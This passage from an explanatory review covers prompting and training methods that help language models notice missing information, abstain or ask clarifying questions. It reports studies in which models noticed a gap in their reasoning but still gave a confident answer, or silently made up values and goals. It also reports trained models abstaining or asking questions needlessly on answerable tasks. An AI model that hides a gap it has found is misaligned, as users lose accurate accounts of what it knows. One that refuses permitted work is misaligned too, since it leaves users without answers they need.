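|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, baseline | 100% | 13.1% | 86.9% |
| TruthfulQA, answers withheld at random | 87.6% | 11.5% | 76.1% |
| TruthfulQA, self-questioning | 87.6% | 8.9% | 78.7% |
| Natural Questions, baseline | 100% | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Natural Questions, answers withheld at random | 83.0% | 34.2% | 48.8% |
| Natural Questions, self-questioning | 83.0% | 27.4% | 55.6% |

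On TruthfulQA, withholding answers at random would have produced 1.6 of the 4.2 points, so the method's choice of which answers to withhold accounts for at most the other 2.6. On Natural Questions, random withholding would have produced 7.0 points, and the method's choice accounts for at most 6.8.

Şenol also compared each abstention on TruthfulQA with the baseline's answer to the same question. About 69% of abstentions were on questions the baseline had got right. Abstaining at random would have made that 87%, so the confidence scores carry a little information. The method gave up about two right answers for every wrong one it avoided. This trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

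The tradeoff was much better on Natural Questions, where the share of wrong answers fell by 13.8 points and the share of right answers fell by only 3.2. Some of this may be because the facts the model wrote down helped it answer, rather than because it abstained on the right questions.

The threshold gives only coarse control. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.80 lowered the answer rate on TruthfulQA from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the confidence scores were clustered near the top of the scale. Qwen-72B's confidence was also high in the reference-game study, averaging 91% overall and still 87% on the items where it asked for clarification.

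These results don't isolate the effect of the questions. Self-questioning allowed the model to abstain, and its final prompt on TruthfulQA listed "ABSTAIN" beside the answer options, but the baselines did not allow it. Being allowed to abstain might therefore account for some of the gain. The TruthfulQA baseline was also a weak form of chain-of-thought prompting, since it instructed the model to "think silently" and return only the letter of an option. A better test of whether the list is necessary would be to request an answer and a confidence score in one prompt, withhold the least confident 12.4% of answers, and compare the results with those of self-questioning.

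The experiment also tests what a model remembers, including misconceptions it may hold with complete confidence, so it gives little evidence about whether the same model would notice that an abstract leaves out the number of dropouts.

### Eight models with almost the same score

The baseline scores on TruthfulQA are strangely similar. When the prompt simply asked for an answer, eight of the eleven models got between 89.0% and 89.2% right, a difference of about two questions out of 817. The eight include Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, as well as Claude 5 Sonnet and GPT-5.5. Even eight equally able models would typically have scores spread over about three percentage points if they made their mistakes independently. So either these models missed nearly the same 90 questions, or something in the experiment made their scores match.

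Errors in the answer key could cause shared mistakes, because every model that knew the right answer would be marked wrong on the same questions. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's official answers are wrong or outdated. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for such errors in cybersecurity benchmarks by taking questions on which at least half the models chose the same supposedly wrong option and checking them against authoritative sources. The key was wrong in 23.8% of these cases and right in 65.4%. The same check on Şenol's saved replies would show how many of the shared mistakes are real.

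The wording of the options may also reveal the answer. Şenol balanced the positions of the correct options, which removes clues from position but not from wording. According to *judging by the cover*, 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose between the options without seeing the question, and it got 83% right on a revised, two-option version of the benchmark. However, that training taught the model to use the clues, and models without that training may not use them. In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, TruthfulQA's creators compared scores on the old and revised versions and concluded that models were probably not exploiting the flaw much. They also found that the most capable models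 now often score highest, a pattern largely absent from Şenol's results.

Models may also have seen the questions during training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that its developers accidentally included TruthfulQA in their training data. But this would not easily explain the score of an old model such as Mistral 7B. Results in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) imply that Mistral 7B got about 54% of TruthfulQA right and Llama 3 70B about 72%. Şenol's figures are 89% and 81%, which puts Mistral 7B ahead. Different prompts and answer options could explain part of the discrepancy.

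Scores on Natural Questions are similarly close, with Llama 3 8B getting 61.3% right and GPT-5.5 59.0%. In *DRIFT* (2026), three other small models scored between 23.5% and 33.7% on an open version of the benchmark. A technical fault, such as several model names leading to the same model, could also explain the figures, though the paper contains no direct evidence of one.

Self-questioning improved the results of all eleven models, but they should not count as eleven separate confirmations until someone explains the match. Şenol reports a p-value of 0.00049, the smallest that a one-sided test on eleven pairs can produce (1/2¹¹). That calculation treats the models as independent, and eight of them may not be. Those eight also gained the least. Their wrong answers fell by 2.6 points on average, and withholding answers at random would have produced 1.0 point of that fall. For the other three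 (both Llama 3 models and DeepSeek Flash), the fall averaged 8.6 points. If the questions that most models miss are largely ones with a faulty answer key, abstaining on them improves the score without showing that a model recognised the limits of its knowledge.

### The cost in model calls

Şenol describes the main version of self-questioning as having three stages, but the second stage runs once for each item on the model's list of what it needs to know. The number of calls to the model therefore depends on the length of that list.

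| | Calls for one question | Calls with five listed items |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse thinking | 1, with a longer reply | 1 |
| Identify-then-Verify | 5 to a small model, 1 to a large one, 1 to answer | 7 |
| Self-questioning, main version | 2 + number of items | 7 |
| Self-questioning, adaptive version | 3 + number of items | 8 |

Identify-then-Verify and self-questioning skip the last call or two when they don't go on to answer the question. Reverse thinking used about 2.3 times as many tokens as ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and took 1.8 times as long. Liu and colleagues also describe a fuller version that makes a separate call for each prerequisite, for each of that prerequisite's own prerequisites, and so on. With three prerequisites at every level, the third level alone would need up to 27 calls. They report an average of about 500 tokens per problem,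 which suggests that the experiments used the single-prompt version.

In a review that puts seven questions to 50 abstracts, a single prompt holding the fixed list takes 50 calls, while running Identify-then-Verify or self-questioning separately for each question could take 2,450. For a repetitive task like this, it would take far fewer calls to have the model draft a list once by working back from what the review needs, let a person delete the irrelevant items, and use the result on every abstract. Generating a new list each time makes more sense when the questions vary too much for any fixed list to fit.

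## Making the model act on a gap it has found

However the model gets its list of questions, it also has to act on the gaps it notices. A model could write "not stated" beside the question about dropouts and then, two sentences later, say that 109 people completed the trial. DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of mistake with the missing discount in the problem about Kyle's book.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

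Gu, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They gave incomplete questions to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Some questions were maths problems from Fan and colleagues' collection, and the rest came from the history, maths, science and medical parts of AbstentionBench. For each response, a judge model separately recorded whether the reasoning detected that something was missing and whether the final reply abstained. Five people labelled 300 responses for each of these two judgements, and the judge matched their labels about 96% of the time.

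Dividing one rate by the other gives the share of noticed gaps on which a model acted:

abstention after detection = abstention rate ÷ detection rate

This works only if a model never abstains without having noticed the gap. The researchers had people check 200 abstentions and found no exceptions.

They then tried two remedies. The first was a prompt that told the model to check first that all the necessary information was present, say so if anything was missing, and otherwise answer as briefly as it could. The second, Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to begin by setting out what the question gives and what it asks for, and then to write "answerable" or "unanswerable". After "unanswerable", the model had to stop reasoning and explain what was missing. Training started with 1,091 example responses in this format. A second stage rewarded the model for keeping to the format, acting in line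 with its own verdict, and abstaining or answering correctly.

| | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstained after noticing | Answerable questions answered | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untreated | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 100% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, check-first prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
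| Qwen, untreated | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, check-first prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Without the prompt, both models gave a definite answer in about 60% of the cases where they had found a gap. The prompt almost eliminated this behavior, which accounts for most of the prompt's effect. If the DeepSeek model had found no more gaps than before but acted on 93.3% of them, it would have abstained on 42% of the questions. If it had found more gaps but acted on them as rarely as before, it would have abstained on only 23%. With the prompt, nearly all its remaining failures were gaps it did not find.

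The prompt combined a check with permission to report a gap, so the permission may have accounted for much of the effect. The instruction to be brief may also have helped. It cut the DeepSeek model's average response to incomplete questions from about 2,600 tokens to about 700, which left less room to build an answer on an assumption.

### What the training cost

Judge-Then-Solve led to more needless abstentions than the prompt did. On answerable questions, DeepSeek's needless-abstention rate was 0.4% with the prompt and 7.6% after training, and Qwen's was 1.2% with the prompt and 5.3% after training.

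The last column of the table probably understates the loss of accuracy on answerable questions, because it seems to cover only the questions a model answered. After the first stage of training alone, the Qwen model answered 76.8% of the answerable questions and had a correct rate of 89.0%, which would be impossible if both figures were shares of the same total. If so, the share of all answerable questions that DeepSeek got right fell from 91.8% to 88.7% with the prompt and to 80.2% with training. Qwen's share fell from 97.5% to 92.9% with the prompt and to 88.5% with training. Gu and colleagues call the trade-off mild, but losing nine to twelve points with training is a lot for anyone whose questions mostly have answers.

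The training looks even less impressive under the signal-detection formulas used earlier. Discrimination (d') was about 2.7 for both models with the prompt, but after training it was about 2.6 for DeepSeek and 2.2 for Qwen. These estimates are rough because the needless-abstention rates are so close to zero, but they suggest that, compared with the prompt, the training mainly made the models more likely to abstain overall. That may still be desirable in medicine, where a made-up premise can do real harm.

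Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and correct abstentions without requiring a verdict first, raised abstention to 52.7% for DeepSeek and 63.6% for Qwen. The check-first prompt did as well without any training. Adding example responses and a reward for suitable length, still without the verdict, raised the rates to 61.1% and 69.2%. Writing the verdict first seems to have helped DeepSeek a lot and Qwen only a little. However, the researchers trained each version only once, so luck may explain some of the difference.

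Someone who can't train a model can enforce the same rule with a program that makes two calls. The first call returns only a verdict, and the program requests an answer only if the verdict is "answerable". This prevents the model from answering after it reports a gap, even when the gap isn't real. It doesn't make the verdict more accurate. A similar separate first check by Xie and colleagues hardly improved on a plain instruction.

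### Settling the gap without telling the user

Instead of abstaining, a model may decide for itself what the missing information should be. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* by removing either a premise or the goal from maths problems. One problem was to convert a bicycle's speed of 20 feet per minute to inches per second. Removing the premise leaves the question without the speed in feet per minute, while removing the goal leaves only the statement that the bicycle travels at that speed.

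Five reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, received 1,311 of these incomplete problems. When given only the problem, they asked for a missing premise about 26% of the time and for a missing goal about 15% of the time. When told to ask a clarification question if they needed information, they asked about half the time in both cases. They also asked needless questions on 0% to 8% of the complete problems, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

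Reasoning was available for two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus. Huang and colleagues used a judge model to examine the cases where these models should have asked but didn't. When a premise was missing, 19–28% of the failures contained reasoning that identified the need to ask. In one case, the reasoning included the sentence "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer" and a draft question for the user, but the final reply gave an answer instead. In 74–81% of the failures, the model tried to resolve the gap without asking, for instance by assuming a value.

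Models detected missing goals even less often. In about 95–98% of these failures, the model made up a goal and pursued it. For example, a model told only the bicycle's speed might calculate how far it travels in an hour, although nobody asked for that. The reasoning identified the need to ask in at most 5% of these failures. The judge read only the first ten steps of longer reasoning, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

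Huang and colleagues conclude that these models lack the habit of asking more than the ability to notice what is missing, partly because the questions the models did ask were usually about the right thing. Their figures only partly support this, because in most failures the model never explicitly recognized that it should ask. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the untreated models had noticed the gap in only 33% (DeepSeek) and 40% (Qwen) of their failures. A prompt therefore needs both questions that help the model find gaps and a rule for what to do about them, though on these numbers finding gaps is the bigger problem.

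Training can also change how often a model asks about a gap. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,800 of DeepSeek-R1's good responses, once with the reasoning included and once with only the final replies. The version trained only on final replies asked for a missing premise 78% of the time, compared with 57% for the version trained with the reasoning. But it also asked more needless questions and solved fewer of the complete problems (73% against 81% on the easier set, and 41% against 55% on the harder one).

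### Stop, ask or assume

A model that has found a gap can stop and report it, ask the user for the missing information, or state an assumption and continue. If the prompt's only instruction is "do not guess", the choice is left to the model.

How the model should handle a gap depends largely on who has the missing information. Someone who wants the number of dropouts from the insomnia abstract can't supply it, so the model should write "not stated" and perhaps add that the full paper may give the number. If someone asks "Did it work?", they know what they meant, so the model could clear up the question by asking them.

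When the user does have the information, the choice between asking and assuming comes down to cost. Let p be the chance that the assumption is right, L the harm done by an answer based on a wrong one, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is better when

(1 − p) × L > c

Someone asking for a summary probably won't mind whether it comes as a paragraph or a list, so a question about layout is more trouble than it's worth. But for the owner who asked how much prednisone to give a dog without mentioning its weight, even a fairly good guess at the weight could lead to a harmful dose. *Ask or Answer* (2026) describes a system that learns to weigh the burden of a clarifying question against the improvement it would bring in conversations about health misinformation.

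A model can sometimes answer without asking for the missing value or assuming one, by explaining how to use it. For example, it can tell the dog's owner to multiply the prescribed dose per kilogram by the dog's weight.

### Giving the model a checklist of things to ask for

The analysis of conversation logs behind Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* confirmed that people often leave things out of their requests. A checklist can help a model ask about what is missing. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis produced checklists automatically, which led to the gains mentioned earlier of about 33 points on incomplete programming tasks and 14 points on school maths problems.

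The method starts from tasks with known solutions. One model uses a draft guideline and the solution to turn an incomplete request into a complete one, and another model tries to solve the task from that request alone. An optimiser then revises the guideline to increase the number of correct solutions, while a filter rejects requests that copy too much of the solution. For programming, the resulting guideline covers details such as the exact function names, the order of the inputs, whether the function should preserve the order of a list, and how it should handle an empty list.

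The researchers put the guideline into the model's standing instructions together with a procedure:

1. Work out from the guideline which pieces of information the task requires.
2. Check the request for each one. It counts as present only if the request states it explicitly, and not if it could take several plausible values.
3. Ask the user for whatever is missing.
4. Answer once everything is there.

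The guideline is a guiding-question prompt with a rule for acting on the answers. It helped more with programming than with maths, probably because the gaps in the programming tasks were harder to see. Without the guideline, GPT-4.1-mini abstained on 94.6% of the maths questions, which had lost all their context. It never abstained on the incomplete programming tasks, since each request looked complete enough to attempt. The guideline increased abstention most on programming and medical questions, where the model had seldom detected a problem.

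The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. The "user" was another language model that could see the correct solution and was told to infer any missing details the solution didn't contain. Real users may not know the answers or may misunderstand the questions. Richter and colleagues compared the guideline with a generic instruction and with no instruction, but they don't make clear which comparison produced the 33- and 14-point gains. If it was the one with no instruction, permission to ask explains part of the improvement.

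Automatic prompt tuning can make a model less likely to report missing information. In the same experiments, the researchers used a standard optimiser to tune the prompt for the maths questions, with correct answers as its only target. GPT-4.1-mini's abstention rate fell from 94.6% to 15.8%, but its accuracy stayed at about 1% because the information was still missing, so wrong answers had replaced the abstentions.

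### Whether models ask for everything they need

Asking a question doesn't guarantee that the model learns enough to answer. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, tested this with the AskBench benchmark. They removed details or made them vague in 400 questions from maths, medicine, science and general reasoning tests, and listed what was missing from each (3.7 details on average in a sample they checked). The model had up to three turns and was required to answer on the last. A judge model played the user and revealed only what the model asked about.

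| | Correct answers | Obtained every missing detail before answering | Kept asking after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Ask-first prompt | 49.1% | 50.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to ask | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |

Gemini answered more than half the questions correctly, although it rarely collected all the details. Some of the deleted details may not have mattered, and a capable model can often guess from what remains. Final accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model asks. In a similar example from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a 30-billion-parameter model got 60–70% of the cases in a medical benchmark right from the incomplete initial description alone.

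The ask-first prompt, which Zhao and colleagues apparently gave to the same small Qwen model, told the model to take an expert's point of view, ask for any missing key information before giving advice, and answer directly if nothing was missing. On graduate-level science questions, this raised the share of conversations in which the model obtained every detail from 15% to 56%. On maths problems, the share was 34% with or without the prompt. A general instruction to ask can thus work well in one subject and fail in another, which favours checklists written for the task.

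The trained model did better on both. Its training penalised answering before the last turn and rewarded questions about the listed details. Something other than better questioning may explain part of its higher accuracy, though. Its score on complete medical exam questions also rose, from 65.3% to 93.6%, and practice at asking questions is very unlikely to have taught it that much medicine. The maths results are more convincing because accuracy on complete problems barely changed (76% to 78%), while accuracy on incomplete ones rose from 42% to 73%.

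The trained model also became too ready to ask questions. On a separate set of tasks that were already clear, it responded directly only 62.5% of the time, while the original model always did. Every published rate for these tasks is a multiple of one eighth, so there were probably only eight tasks and the true rate is uncertain. But the result is unsurprising, because the training used only incomplete questions. The last column of the table doesn't capture this problem, because it counts questions asked after the model has every detail and misses irrelevant ones asked earlier.

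### How many questions, and in what order

The most detailed evidence about what models ask comes from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a study by Harvard researchers and a colleague at Google DeepMind. They built 5,251 problems in which they knew exactly which missing facts would settle the answer. In one maths problem, the quantity to find works out as

F₃ = 3C − F₁ − 25

with C and F₁ both unknown. A model that asks for C and then answers has to make up F₁. The researchers call the smallest group of facts that always settles the answer a minimal sufficient set, which here contains two facts. They also recorded whether the facts a model had collected were enough to determine the answer, whatever answer it then gave. This separates poor questions from poor reasoning.

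On logic puzzles, the models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one in only 0.6% of cases. They were much worse at judging how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right two facts more than 40% of the time, or the right three more than 20% of the time. Telling the models how many to pick helped only modestly. They solved the puzzles when given the missing facts, so the difficulty was knowing what to ask for. The tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were much newer than the models in most of the experiments above.

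This may be the best argument for writing the questions in advance. A fixed list specifies which facts to look for and how many, which the models misjudged.

In the logic and gene-regulation problems, models usually collected more of the information they needed when they spread their questions over several turns than when they asked the same number at once. A poor first question did little damage if the next one was useful. In that case, 12 of 14 models collected enough facts at a rate within five percentage points of their rate after a good first question. In one set of maths problems, however, limiting models to one question per turn often led them to stop too early and guess.

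The order of questions mattered in the medical problems, which followed diagnostic guidelines. For instance, whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. Models reached the right conclusion less often when they asked questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually obtained every fact. A list of questions for a conversation should therefore start with the ones that determine which others are relevant. Order matters less for a list of questions about an abstract, because the model already has the whole text.

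*Lost in Conversation* found that models perform worse when a complete set of instructions is split across several turns. Combining the original request and the user's replies in one new prompt might avoid some of that loss.

### When an assumption is good enough

Models often do guess unstated requirements correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 requirements that a software developer might have for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt included ten of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the replies also met the other ten.

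A requirement counted as guessed if at least 98% of the replies met it. By this strict standard, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements on average. The models did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, and worst on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather.

These guesses were unstable. Models' success rates varied between prompts more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. New versions of a model could also change its defaults without warning. The success rate fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the proportion for stated ones. A minor update to GPT-4o in 2024 made it 48% less likely to write skimmable replies. A prompt that relies on a good default may need retesting after every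 update.

Stating every requirement isn't the solution either. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of requirements in a prompt from one to 19, the models followed each one less reliably, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. A long list of guiding questions could have the same effect, so it makes sense to drop those whose answers would not change anything.

The 41.1% figure is also weak evidence about missing facts. Models can guess that a reader wants a summary first because most readers do, but they have no similar basis for guessing whether 108 or 109 people completed the insomnia trial. Assumptions suit matters of taste and common interpretation, where a wrong guess is easy to spot and correct, but not numbers that someone might copy into a table.

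An assumption also has to be visible. Models rarely stated theirs in Sadi and colleagues' test, so the prompt has to demand it. For the insomnia abstract, a guided prompt could follow its list of questions with these rules:

> If the abstract does not give a fact, write "not stated" and do not estimate it. If my request has several meanings that would lead to different answers, ask me which one I mean. If the choice affects only wording or layout, make it yourself and tell me what you chose. In the final answer, repeat every "not stated" item that affects it.

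The last rule addresses the failures that Gu and colleagues measured, where the gap appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply. The rule about asking would need to change for an automated run over 50 abstracts, where nobody can respond. The model could instead give a separate answer for each meaning, or leave the item for a person to check.
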